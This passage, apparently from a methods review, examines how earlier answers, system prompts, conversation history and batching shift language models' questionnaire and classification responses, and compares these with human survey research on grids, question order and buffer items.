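The arrows for different questions also share a large component. Armstrong averaged them into one direction for each model, then removed it by setting the model's position along that direction to the average for ordinary text, at every token across a band of layers. "Yes" and "No" then no longer differed along that direction. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, compared with 75% or more after removing a random direction. This is strong evidence that the shared direction carries the influence of the first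 answer.

Removing this direction is not a safe way to correct questionnaire results, because it is also part of how a model says yes or no in general. Even with a refined edit that skipped the first token of the text, Qwen3-4B changed its answers to a third of the questions when they were asked one at a time, although 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90% of their answers.

The shared direction also helps explain why the effect can reverse. When Armstrong moved the internal state a fixed distance from "No" toward "Yes", the second answer moved toward "yes" for some questions and toward "no" for others. Three of the models were base models, which are trained to continue text but not instruction-tuned, and Armstrong could compare each with its tuned version.

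| Model | Pairs with a pull: base | Pairs with a pull: tuned | Questions responding in reverse: base | Questions responding in reverse: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 48% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 44% | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 74% | 52% | 0% | 14% |

Instruction tuning made reversed responses more common in all three pairs of models. A later tuned version of the third model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, gave reversed responses to 96% of questions. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the comparison does not show which part of the training caused the increase.

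The instructions at the start of the conversation can also reverse the effect. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 showed a pull in 12% of pairs when it was told to answer as a survey respondent and in 81% when it was called a helpful assistant, with the same questions and inserted answers. The ten components that contributed most to the effect under the first prompt worked in the opposite direction under the second. Armstrong tried both prompts on five other models, and their share of pulls changed by at most 17 percentage points, so a full reversal may be unusual. Still, researchers cannot assume that carry-over measured under one opening instruction will have the same sign under another, which is a reason to treat that instruction as part of the administration format.

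### A history of many answers

As a model works through a questionnaire, its answers accumulate in the conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), named for "accumulated message effects", tested how such a history affects the next judgment, using 12 models and 84,088 requests. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. They judged each of 63 test items in a fresh conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

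Temkit's main result is that a history of earlier answers moves the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average. According to its introduction, models drift toward whichever answer dominates the history. This description differs from the study's formula, which defines a bias score as the probability of a target answer with the history minus its probability without one. The target is "no" after a mostly negative or evenly split history, but "yes" after a mostly positive one.

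| Earlier answers | Target answer | Mean bias score | Change in "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "no" | −0.113 | +11 points |
| Evenly split | "no" | −0.101 | +10 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | +5 points |

A score of −0.113 after mostly negative answers means that "no" became less likely, so all three kinds of history moved the models toward "yes". The five-point figure comes from the average of the three scores, −0.054, but that average mixes changes in "no" with changes in "yes", which partly cancel. On a single scale, the average shift is about nine points toward "yes".

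Other results in the paper support this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments in all ten of its fresh conversations but approved them in all ten after a mostly negative history. Each of those comments has a bias score of −1.00. In two models, Temkit measured the probability of "yes" directly and found that it rose after both negative and positive histories.

Models were thus about six points more lenient after a series of rejections than after a series of approvals. The rejections may have pushed the models toward approval, but the items themselves could also explain the difference. The earlier verdicts were correct, so a mostly negative history also consisted mostly of bad code, offensive comments or unhealthy meals. A mediocre piece of code may look better after nine terrible ones, as in the comparison effects that Schwarz and Bless describe in people. Temkit changed the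 items and the answers together, whereas Armstrong changed only the answer. Comparison cannot explain the whole result, however, because it would predict harsher judgments after a run of good items, and the models became more lenient there too.

The leniency depended mainly on the presence of earlier judgments. In a follow-up on the code-review items, Temkit replaced fifty evenly split judgments with fifty trivia questions and answers. The probability of "no" then fell by 5 points instead of 30 in GPT-4.1 Nano, and by 18 instead of 45 in a small Llama model.

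Some of the findings do not depend on the sign of the bias score. A history changed the model's most common answer in 15% of comparisons with the fresh conversation, with rates of 29% for code and 6% for meals. The effect was also larger when the model had been uncertain, meaning that its ten answers in fresh conversations were divided. The standardized effect was 0.36 for the most uncertain items and 0.15 for items with ten identical answers. This comparison uses the mixed scores, but the size of the shift regardless of direction also rose with uncertainty (a correlation of 0.47).

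Fifty earlier answers had about the same effect as five, so deleting all but the last five answers from a conversation probably does not remove the problem. However, the effect may still grow in some models. In the small Llama model, the probability of "yes" rose by another 4 points between five and fifty turns when the history was mostly negative, and by another 13 points when it was mostly positive.

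Temkit also concludes that the position of earlier answers does not matter. The test placed five "no" judgments before, after or throughout a set of 45 evenly split ones, and the bias scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, respectively. But the same two models averaged about −0.38 on the same items with fifty evenly split judgments and no extra "no" judgments. The five "no" judgments may therefore have had no effect in any position, in which case the test cannot show whether position matters.

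In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the history themselves. Temkit also had three models judge all 21 items from each subject area in one conversation, so that their own answers became the history. The items came in a fixed order, from clearly good to borderline to clearly bad. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14, where the clearly bad items begin. Temkit attributes this drift to the accumulating answers in its main text, but acknowledges in an appendix that a model that ignored the history would have produced much the same rise. Overall, answers in the fixed order did not differ significantly from answers in fresh conversations.

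When Temkit alternated good and bad items, the share of "no" answers did not rise with position. This fits both explanations, because alternating prevents both a one-sided history and a cluster of bad items at the end. Shuffling the items differently in every run, and comparing each answer with the model's answer to the same item in a fresh conversation, would distinguish between the explanations.

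### Personality scores in a running conversation

Carry-over is likely in personality inventories because they contain many statements about the same few traits. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave a 120-item inventory to seven models, all now several generations old. The models rated the items singly in one condition and in sequence in the other. The team then varied the wording, the order of the options and other details to see how often an item received the same score in three runs.

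Rating the items in sequence usually made the scores more consistent than rating them singly. With the options in three different orders, GPT-4 Turbo gave 45% of the items the same score in all three runs when it rated them singly and 91% when it rated them in sequence. Sequential rating did not always help, however. When the instruction varied instead of the option order, GPT-4 Turbo's consistency was 53% for single items and 33% in sequence.

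The conversation history also changed the personality profiles, especially for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Higher consistency is therefore weak evidence that the sequential scores are more accurate. If each answer follows the pattern of the ones before it, three runs can produce very similar profiles that depend on how the conversation began.

To see how strongly the models followed earlier answers, Sandhan and colleagues changed every previous answer in the conversation to option (c), "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate". The models had normally chosen this option for two or three of the 120 items. With the altered history, the two GPT models chose it for 30 to 35 items, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and the smallest Llama model switched to it entirely. Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models still relied partly on an intrinsic personality, but the result shows only that they copied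 earlier answers less than the Gemini and Llama models did. The experiment also can't distinguish copying the letter (c) from copying the neutral opinion, because the two always appeared together.

The two models that switched entirely to option (c) were also the most sensitive to statement order, especially when statements about one trait were grouped together. The GPT models' profiles stayed about the same in all the orders tested, but this does not rule out carry-over, since those profiles had shifted a great deal between single-item and sequential administration.

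Sandhan and colleagues also argue that the sequential scores are closer to human judgments. They had the GPT models play 32 fictional characters and compared the scores with human ratings of those characters. Sequential administration reduced the average error from 6.94 to 6.45 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 with GPT-4 Turbo. These improvements are small, given that choosing answers at random gave an error of 8.21. The test also measures how well a model maintains a role, and the result may not apply to a model answering as itself.

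Newer studies of role-play disagree about whether questionnaire scores drift. In *Stable Personas* (2026), self-report scores changed by 0.2 points or less between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation. Observer ratings of the strongest personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points over the same conversations, so a steady questionnaire score did not mean steady behavior. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models playing patients filled in a standard symptom questionnaire, and scores rose over nine exchanges of neutral conversation in four of the five models tested. For most models, the scores varied by only 2 to 4% between separate conversations. Repeating a conversation would not have revealed the drift, because the scores changed in a similar way each time.

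Current models are still influenced by what they wrote earlier. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on tasks such as coding and mathematics. The user revealed each task piece by piece, and the model replied after each piece. The researchers then replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it produce the final answer again. The average score across 2,973 conversations rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

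In a smaller set of conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 when the team repeated the word to match the length of the original replies. This makes it unlikely that the models did better just because the conversations were shorter. The study measured performance, not dispositions, so it doesn't estimate how much a personality or bias score would change.

Carry-over may also be stronger when all the items concern one topic, as they do in most questionnaires. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) compared a Llama 3.1 model's answers to questions that came up in more than one conversation. The answers sometimes differed, and generally did so more often in single-topic conversations.

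### The QQ equality and saturated answers

If order effects in people and models follow the same mathematical pattern, that might be a clue to a common cause. One candidate is the QQ (quantum question) equality, which Wang and Busemeyer derived from their quantum model of question order. It concerns how often a respondent gives different answers to two yes/no questions, A and B. The equality holds if this happens equally often in both orders:

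P(A yes, B no) + P(A no, B yes) when A comes first = P(A yes, B no) + P(A no, B yes) when B comes first

The QQ equality holds when the share of respondents who give different answers to two questions is the same in both question orders. In the Clinton–Gore poll, those shares were 0.221 and 0.225, even though each man's approval differed by 7 or 8 points between the orders. When Gore came first, the share who said yes to both men was about 7 points higher and the share who said no to both was about 7 points lower, so the two changes nearly cancelled. Probability theory does not require the shares to match, because separate groups answered in the two orders. Kang (2026) explains in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that the equality nevertheless held approximately in 72 sets of human data.

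The equality does not show that the respondents' reasoning was quantum-like. Kang proves that a much simpler process satisfies it as well. Suppose that a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Write a and b for the probability of a yes to A and B when each comes first. The chance of two different answers is then the same in both orders:

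(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

Exchanging a and b leaves this expression unchanged. With r = 0.4 and the poll's first-position figures of 50% for Clinton and 68% for Gore, Clinton's approval in second place would be 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 50 = 57%, and Gore's would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 68 = 61%. The actual figures were 57% and 60%. The process predicts the share of people who give different answers less accurately, at 30% in both orders when the actual share was 22%. One likely reason is that people who trusted one of the two men tended to trust the other.

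Repetition does not explain human order effects in general. It predicts larger effects when the answers to the two questions differ more to begin with, but Kang reports almost no such relationship in human data (a correlation of 0.04). It also can't produce the contrast in the Gingrich–Dole poll, because repeating an answer only brings the totals closer together.

Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the same model whose carry-over reversed with the system prompt in Armstrong's study. The test used 18 question pairs, ten of them from real surveys. For each pair, Kang measured the probability of each first answer, wrote each possible answer into the conversation in turn, and measured the probability of the second answer after it. Kang then multiplied the two probabilities to get the probability of each combination of answers. The equality held within a tolerance of 0.02 for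 5 of the 18 pairs.

These counts are weak evidence of how the model answers, because 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Kang counts a pair as saturated if more than half of the probabilities measured for it put over 99% on one answer. For example, a model might be certain to say yes to whichever question comes first. For saturated pairs, the test does little more than count flips.

| What the first answer does | Different answers, A first | Different answers, B first | QQ equality |
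|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0% | 0% | Holds |
| Flips B but not A | 100% | 0% | Fails |
| Flips both | 100% | 100% | Holds |

The equality holds both when there is no order effect and when the order effect is as large as possible. In a human survey, the percentages reflect differences among hundreds of people, so the equality can constrain them, but a saturated model gives little more than one answer for each order.

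Even those answers depended on the arbitrary assignment of letters to options. The model answered the 13 survey-style pairs with A or B, and Kang ran each pair twice, swapping the letters the second time. The swap changed the verdict on the equality for four pairs. For one pair, the difference between the two sides went from −0.56 to +0.92. Kang also told the model to answer eight of the pairs as a survey respondent, and seven remained saturated.

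Kang tested one small model, but saturation also occurs in other models. In Armstrong's tests of the 19 instruction-tuned models, the model gave at least 99% probability to one answer in about two thirds of question pairs when asked the second question alone. In such cases, a large shift in log-odds can leave the model's written answer unchanged. For example, log-odds of 7 correspond to a 99.9% chance of "yes", and lowering them by 2 reduces that chance only to 99.3%. Researchers who want to treat a model's probabilities like poll percentages should first check how many are close to 0 or 100%.

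### Assimilation, contrast and the missing cause

In survey research, the terms for order effects describe totals. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) explains that Schuman and Presser distinguished in 1981 between consistency effects, in which the percentages for two questions become more alike, and contrast effects, in which they move further apart. Coupling is the difference between how a model answers the second question after a "yes" to the first and how it answers after a "no". Suppose a model says "yes" to the first question half of the time, and a "yes" raises the chance of a second "yes" by ten points while a "no" lowers it by ten. The coupling is strongly positive, but the total for the second question does not change, so a poll would show no order effect.

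For the same reason, the 6 to 22 points in Armstrong's study do not show that models are more sensitive to order than people, whose answers moved by 4 to 12 points in the four polls from Moore's review. A fair comparison requires the same design for both. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) comes close. In its experiment, people and models answered questions about affordable housing at nearby and distant sites, in random order. The order changed the estimated effect of distance by 0.10 to 0.37 in four models, all statistically significant changes, and by 0.04 in people, which was not distinguishable from zero. But the study did not test whether the models differed from the people, and a significant result in one group but not the other does not establish that they did.

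Models show both pulls and pushes, and Armstrong's one-word change proves that the earlier answer can cause either. Carry-over in models resembles assimilation and contrast in this respect, but the resemblance does not extend to the explanations. In people, one proposed cause of contrast is the conversational rule against repetition, which should matter most when one question covers part of the other. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 88% of all pairs showed no pull, including many that barely overlap, such as whether an animal is dangerous and whether it is cute. The rule against repetition is too narrow to explain such a general push.

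People follow different rules as survey respondents and as helpers, so the change from pushes to pulls under the assistant prompt is consistent with a conversational explanation. However, the other models Armstrong tested changed much less, and the prompt could have changed how the model used its earlier answer in many ways unrelated to conversational rules.

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) repeated the part-whole experiment on relationship and life satisfaction with 1,040 runs of an older GPT model. The correlation between the two answers was −.446 when the life question came first and −.490 when the relationship question came first. If half of the runs used each order, chance could easily account for the difference. In the large human replication the correlations were .44 and .38, so neither people nor the model showed the jump from .32 to .67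 found in the original study.

The negative sign of the correlations is more informative than the effect of question order. In people, the two answers correlate partly because some people have happier lives than others. Repeated runs of one model don't differ in this way, so the answers should be unrelated unless the first one affects the second. If both scales run in the same direction, the correlations mean that a higher first answer pushed the second one lower, whichever question came first. A rule against repetition might explain this, but the two conditions differed only in question order, so they can't test that explanation.

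A researcher could test this better by writing in a high or low answer about the relationship and measuring how much it changes the answer about life as a whole, with and without the joint lead-in from the human experiment. If the rule is responsible, the lead-in should make the effect stronger. The lead-in should make little difference when questions about work and leisure also come first, as it did in people. If the effect is just as strong without the lead-in, or between unrelated questions, it has another cause.

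## Grids and single questions in human surveys

A survey grid lists several items in rows and the options of a shared answer scale in columns. In an item-by-item layout, each item has its own copy of the scale and appears either on a separate page or below the previous item on the same page. Grids take up less space on paper and require less scrolling on a screen. They also let respondents see every item before answering any, which they cannot do when each item has its own page.

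### What changes for the respondent

People use the layout of a questionnaire to work out what its questions mean. Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2004) proposed that people do this by following a few simple rules, including "near means related". Respondents who follow this rule may assume that the items in a grid are about the same thing and answer them similarly.

The shared scale can also create a correlation between answers that does not come from the opinions the items are meant to measure, as Revilla, Toninelli and Ochoa (2015) explain in *An experiment comparing grids and item-by-item formats in web surveys*. For example, a person biased toward "agree" will show that bias in every row.

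A grid also makes it easy to satisfice, which means settling for an acceptable answer to save effort. The most extreme form of satisficing in a grid is straightlining, or choosing the same option for every item. Non-differentiation is a broader term for answers that vary less than the person's opinions do.

Straight lines don't always come from satisficing. Revilla and colleagues asked people whether they had ever done things that people disapprove of, and someone who had done none of them would truthfully answer "no" every time. A straight line is a stronger sign of satisficing when some items contradict each other.

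Respondents usually finish grids faster than single questions, but they are not necessarily being careless, since they read the scale only once and load fewer pages. Some researchers think grids are harder because a page full of rows and columns looks daunting, and that this discourages effort.

### How straightlining changes correlations

Suppose ten people rate three statements about anxiety from 1 ("does not describe me") to 5 ("describes me exactly"). The third statement is reversed, so an anxious person should give it a low rating. Eight people answer carefully, and two straightline, giving all three statements the same rating.

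| Respondents | "I worry about things" | "I get stressed easily" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three careful | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Three careful | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One careful | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| One careful | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| One straightliner | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One straightliner | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Among the eight careful people, the first two statements correlate at .50, and the first and third at −.50. Adding the two straightliners raises the first correlation to .75 and changes the second to +.25. This makes worry and stress look more closely related than they are, and makes people who worry look slightly more likely to stay calm. If both straightliners had chosen 3 every time, neither correlation would have changed, so the distortion depends on which answer straightliners repeat.

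Researchers often summarize such correlations with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of items gives the same picture of a person. For k items with an average correlation of r, its standardized form is:

alpha = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

For the first two statements, the straightliners raise alpha from .67 to .86. A researcher would normally conclude that the questionnaire had improved, although a fifth of the respondents ignored the content. A higher alpha in a grid could therefore reflect either better items or more straightlining, and a researcher can't tell which without also checking the reversed items.

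### Experiments on layout

Couper, Traugott and Lamias ran one of the first experiments on grids in a web survey about affirmative action, to which they invited 1,602 University of Michigan students (*Web Survey Design and Administration*, 2001). Some students answered 16 items in grids of three to five, and others answered them one per page. Students took an average of 168 seconds to answer the grids and 194 seconds to answer the single items. Correlations between items were slightly higher in the grids, but not significantly so. Students also gave fewer "don't know" and "not applicable" answers in the grids, which is an advantage of that format.

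Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad found stronger effects with eight agree–disagree items. People took 60 seconds when all eight were in one grid and 99 seconds when each had its own page. Alpha was higher when more items shared a page. MeasuringU, a user-research company, reports an alpha of .62 for the single grid and .51 for separate pages. By the formula above, the average correlation between two items was only about .17 in the grid and .12 on separate pages.

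The people who saw the single grid also straightlined more, and their answers to the two reversed items were less closely related to their other answers. The anxiety example shows the same pattern. Peytchev reanalyzed the data in 2005 and concluded that the higher correlations might reflect more measurement error rather than better measurement.

Several other teams found little or no effect on correlations. Callegaro, Shand-Lubbers and Dennis (2009) used health questions and found no significant difference in alpha, and reversed items were no weaker in the grid. Yan (2005) tested whether people see items as more related when they are placed close together. The study presented six loosely related items in a grid, one below another on a single page, or on separate pages. Layout had no significant effect on alpha or on how related people said the items were.

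A grid can make each person's answers less varied even when alpha hardly changes. Revilla and colleagues gave two sets of 14 items to 1,608 members of a Spanish online panel. On smartphones, some people saw each set as a grid and others saw it as separate questions. In the first round of the survey, alpha for the items about immigrants was .93 in the grid and .94 for separate questions, and alpha for the items about drinking alcohol was .88 in the grid and .85 for separate questions. But the variance of each person's answers about alcohol, which were given on a scale from 0 to 10, averaged 5.94 in the grid and 6.98 for separate questions.

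In a model that combined both rounds of the survey, answers to separate questions varied more than answers to a grid on both topics, although the result for immigrants was only just significant (p = .045). The version with separate questions also had larger buttons and fitted the screen better. These features are unlikely to explain the extra variation, because the variation in answers did not differ between the two smartphone versions on three other sets of questions that neither version presented as a grid.

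Experience with surveys may also affect the results. In *Effects of design in web surveys*, Toepoel, Das and Van Soest compared trained members of a panel with new ones. Layout affected both groups in mostly the same way, but trained members answered faster and showed higher correlations when several items shared a screen. Toepoel and her colleagues take this as a sign that the trained members were using shortcuts.

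*Research eyes optimized design for web, mail surveys* (Gayman, 2023) describes a survey of Nebraska adults in which Kristen Olson and two colleagues randomly varied whether people saw a grid or single items. People who saw single items straightlined less, both on paper and on screens. They also chose the last two options on the scale less often, so the layout affected which answers people gave as well as how much those answers varied.

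*Gridlocked* (Richards, Powell and colleagues, 2016) found more straightlining in grids than in separate items, for all five sets of questions in a health survey of people exposed to the September 11 attacks. The 14,613 web respondents saw grids on large screens and separate items on small ones. In four of the five sets, people who saw separate items gave more negative answers, such as reporting more symptoms of depression. But the researchers could not assign devices at random, and smartphone users were younger and less educated. Although the analysis adjusted for age, education and gender, other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

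The survey also allowed a rough test of accuracy, because people had reported many of the same diagnoses in an earlier round. On average, each person mentioned 1.6 diagnoses in only one of the two rounds. This number did not differ significantly between layouts, so less straightlining did not come with more consistent reports.

*The impact of grid format questions on survey responses* (Jones, 2024) reports an experiment in which the polling company YouGov asked 5,000 American adults 6 or 12 items about Christianity and the state, either in a grid or on separate screens. The results differed little between the two layouts. Respondents skipped significantly more items in the grid, but skipping was rare in both layouts. Alpha and straightlining did not differ significantly.

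Contrary to Jones's prediction, people straightlined less on the six core items when they answered 12 items than when they answered six. The 12-item version had four reversed items, and the six-item version had one. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, straightlining on the other core items varied almost linearly with the number of reversed items people had already seen. Reversed items may therefore prevent some straightlining as well as reveal it.

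### One item at a time against all at once

*Presenting Survey Items One at a Time Compared to All at Once* (2012) is the largest comparison. Nosek, Sriram and Umansky ran two experiments with volunteers on the research website Project Implicit and judged the layouts by five criteria. In the first, 10,737 people received 17 items about social hierarchy and skin tone. In the second, they varied the layout of every questionnaire in the session. The table gives results for the participants who also received a 30-item questionnaire about morality.

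| Criterion | First experiment: all at once | First experiment: one at a time | Second experiment: all at once | Second experiment: one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the study | 86.1% | 85.6% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Items left unanswered | 13% | 6% | 14% | 7% |
| Alpha | .880 | .878 | .679 | .705 |
| Correlation with political views | .24 | .25 | .30 | .28 |
| Time for the main questionnaire | 149 s | 154 s | 232 s | 221 s |

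The alphas and correlations in the second experiment are averages over the five parts of the morality questionnaire. Correlation with political views is a check on validity, because earlier research linked both questionnaires to politics.

Nosek and colleagues conclude that asking one item at a time was at least as good as showing all the items at once on all five criteria. Its clearest advantage was that it halved the missing data. The other differences are small, and a few favor the all-at-once layout. That layout was slightly faster in the first experiment (p = .03) and gave a stronger correlation between politics and concern for purity in the second (p = .006).

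Layout may not explain the reduction in missing data, because people had to choose an answer or click "Decline to Answer" on the single-item pages but could leave items blank on the long page. The long page was also not a true grid, since each item had its own drop-down menu instead of sharing columns with the others. The experiments are good evidence that showing items one at a time doesn't harm reliability or validity, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a shared scale.

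The effect of true grids on missing data also varies between studies. In a paper health questionnaire for women over 70, Iglesias, Birks and Torgerson (2001) found that 26.6% of those who got a grid missed at least one of 12 items, compared with 8.5% of those who got separate questions. Among the Michigan students, missing data were less common with grids.

*Alternative Layouts for Grid Questions in PC and Mobile Web Surveys* (Vehovar, Couper and Čehovin, 2023) compared a grid with four item-by-item layouts in a web survey of 4,644 people. It recommends item-by-item layouts on computers as well as phones, based on ten indicators of answer quality and 20 survey estimates. The evidence on straightlining and skipped items mostly supports this advice, although the size of the benefit varies with the items and the respondents.

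### Separating related questions with buffer items

Asking one question per page does not prevent an earlier question from affecting a later one. Researchers who expect such an effect often put unrelated questions, called buffer items, between the two. *Buffer items* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1992) describes several experiments in which adding more buffers did not weaken the effect, contrary to what researchers usually assume.

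In one series of experiments, the political scientist George Bishop asked Americans what their representative in Congress had done for their district. People who had just struggled with this question were more likely to say they paid little attention to public affairs. Bishop then separated the two questions with 33, 40 or 101 unrelated items, which took 7 to 17 minutes to answer. The effect stayed about the same size.

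A single relevant question had a larger effect. In a survey of 597 people, 21% of those not first asked about their representative said that they followed politics only now and then or hardly at all. That share was 39.4% among people who had first answered the question about their representative, and 29.6% when the interviewer also asked, in between, how good the representative's public relations work was. The extra question suggested that the representative might be to blame for people's ignorance. Schwarz and Hippler report that 29.6% was not significantly above 21%, but nearly half of the original increase remained.

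Buffer items can also reverse the direction of an effect. American students rated how much they agreed that citizens should be free to speak in public, after a question about the same right for either a parent-teacher association or the Ku Klux Klan. When the two questions were adjacent, students supported free speech less after the question about the parent-teacher association than after the one about the Klan. When eight buffer items separated the questions, they supported it more after the one about the parent-teacher association.

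Schwarz and Hippler explain the reversal with the conversational rule against repetition, which applies only while people see the two questions as a pair. With a few buffer questions in between, people no longer see the connection but still have the group in mind, so thinking about it affects their answer. In a similar study of German students and a far-right party, support for free speech dropped with six buffers and returned to its normal level with 31. The contrast effect without buffers was not statistically significant there, so the full pattern is less certain than the reversal among American students.

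### When layout changes the effect of question order

It is hard to predict whether a grid strengthens or weakens order effects. In a 1989 telephone survey, Tourangeau and colleagues found larger order effects when they asked related questions in a block than when they scattered them among other topics. A grid also groups related questions, but it lets people read ahead, which they can't do when they hear the questions one at a time over the telephone.

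*A comparison of question order effects on item-by-item and grid formats* reports an experiment that varied order and layout together, in a Hungarian online survey in November 2018. The target item asked how far people agreed that social benefits and services prevent widespread poverty, from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). The researchers expected people to disagree more if they had just rated the statement that benefits make people lazy. They assigned people at random to one of three orders and one of two layouts:

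| Order | Separate pages | One grid |
|---|---|---|
| Laziness item after the target | No significant difference | Comparison group |
| Laziness item directly before the target | Significantly more disagreement | No significant difference |
| Laziness item, then a buffer item, then the target | Significantly more disagreement | No significant difference |

The laziness item affected answers about poverty only when each item had its own page. The buffer item, about whether benefits strain the economy, did not remove the effect. This fits Schwarz and Hippler's argument that a buffer's content matters more than its presence. The buffer was another criticism of benefits, so it gave people no reason to disregard the laziness item.

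The evidence that the grid prevented an order effect is weaker than it may appear from the table. The researchers excluded 275 people who answered on small screens, leaving about 140 in each group. Because the answers had a standard deviation of 1.2, the researchers would probably have missed a difference of less than about 0.3 points. The main analysis also compared each group with the first grid group, and did not directly test whether the order effect was larger on separate pages than in the grid.

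YouGov found the same pattern when 2,000 American adults rated the Democratic and Republican parties on a seven-point scale (Jones, 2024, *How does question order impact survey responses?*). When the parties were on separate screens, people rated their own party about half a point lower if they had rated the other party first. The order made no significant difference when both parties were on the same screen. Jones compares the effect to the norm of evenhandedness in the old experiments on communist reporters, suggesting that people who have criticized the other party may feel they should be less generous to their own.

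The Hungarian researchers suggest that people think harder about items on separate pages, so an earlier item has more influence there. The order effect was stronger among people who were more conscientious or more interested in politics, which supports this explanation. But layout did not significantly affect how many people straightlined (9.5% overall) or skipped the target item (3.7%), and both should have been more common in the grid if people were answering it carelessly.

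Jones's simpler explanation is that people answering a grid see both questions at once, so the order matters less. The same could apply to a language model given a battery, since it also receives every item before answering the first.

If Jones is right, items in a grid could still influence each other without causing an order effect. Suppose people rate their own party at +1.5 when they have seen no other question, and at +1.0 when they have the other party in mind. In a grid, they might give +1.0 whichever party comes first. The order effect would then be zero, even though thinking about the other party had lowered every rating by half a point.

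To detect such an influence, a researcher has to compare answers in the grid with answers from people who have not yet seen the other item. In the Hungarian experiment, people who rated the target on its own page before reaching the laziness item answered similarly to people who could see both items in a grid. The experiment therefore gives no sign that merely seeing the laziness item in the grid changed people's answers, although a small influence is possible.

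Based on two experiments, Jones favors separate screens to reduce skipped items but recommends a grid for questions that are likely to affect each other. A researcher who replaces a grid with separate screens to discourage straightlining may therefore introduce an order effect that the grid had prevented.

Many web surveys mix the two layouts unintentionally, because the software shows a grid on computers and separate questions on phones. If the laziness item came first in such a survey, phone users could look more critical of welfare than computer users, even if the two groups held the same views.

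## Many items in one prompt

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a grid is a battery, a single prompt containing all the items. Researchers use batteries mainly to save money, because they send the instructions once instead of once per item. This seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Xie and Alanwar cite a study by Pipal and colleagues in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in most current models.

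However, accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, so Xie and Alanwar measured how often a model changes its decision on an item when the other items in the prompt are different.

### The same item among different neighbors

The experiment covered three tasks: rating the harm in social-media comments, grading students' short answers, and working out how many stars a reviewer had given. For each task, Xie and Alanwar randomly divided 2,000 items into batches of 25, three times. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters rated every item both in its batches and alone. The researchers then converted the ratings into yes/no decisions, such as whether a student's answer was correct. They always took the model's most likely token, so random sampling cannot explain the changes.

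One student, asked how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance, wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." The answer is correct, and Qwen3-4B graded it as correct when the prompt contained no other answers. The model graded it as only partly correct in two random batches and as correct in a third. Each time, it gave its chosen grade a probability of at least 0.85.

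Any edit to a prompt would change some decisions. To account for this, Xie and Alanwar kept the batches the same and made trivial edits, such as renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction. The last column of the table shows how many more decisions changed in new random batches than after the trivial edit with the largest effect.

| Task and model size | Decisions that change in new random batches | Excess over trivial edits |
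|---|---|---|
| Harm and grading, 4–9 billion parameters | 11–22% | 6.5–13.3 points |
| Harm and grading, 14–32 billion parameters | 6–15% | 4.2–9.1 points |
| Star ratings, 4–9 billion parameters | 2.9–3.9% | 1.4–2.0 points |

An accuracy check would have missed most of this. Xie and Alanwar compared the ratings with human labels using AUROC, the chance that a model rates a truly harmful comment above a harmless one. Across the harm and grading tasks, batching changed AUROC by −0.033 to +0.010 in the five smaller models. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 decisions wrong in each of two batchings, and 18 of those errors are on the same items. Its accuracy is 75% both times, but 14 decisions differ because seven are wrong only in the first batching and seven only in the second.

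Batching also changed how often some models called comments harmful. Granite called 59% of the comments harmful when it saw them one at a time and 43% in batches, and Gemma 4 fell from 49% to 31%. Qwen3-4B (58% and 60%) and GLM-4 (48% both times) hardly changed. Granite therefore looks like the strictest of these four models when comments are shown singly but the third strictest when they are batched, so a ranking by strictness would partly reflect how the models react to the format.

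Star ratings were the easiest of the three tasks, with an AUROC of 0.96 against at most 0.83 for the other two, and few decisions depended on the batch. But the decision was only whether a review deserved four stars or more. The rating itself changed for 16 to 21% of reviews, usually to a neighboring value. The 16 to 21% figure is the relevant one for personality inventories, because they average the ratings themselves.

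Models changed their decisions between batches even on items they were sure about when they saw them alone. Those decisions flipped 6 to 21% of the time, compared with 14 to 38% for items they were unsure about. Even with only five items per prompt, 9 to 16% of harm and grading decisions differed from the single-item ones, compared with 12 to 23% with fifty.

### Why a small influence flips many decisions

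The flip rate measures how far a model's decisions are from being separable, that is, independent of the rest of the batch. If an item gets a yes in a random batch with probability p, its expected flip rate is 2p(1 − p), because two decisions differ if they are yes then no or no then yes, each with probability p(1 − p). The flip rate for a set of items is the average across items. It is zero only if every p is 0 or 1, which means that the decisions are separable.

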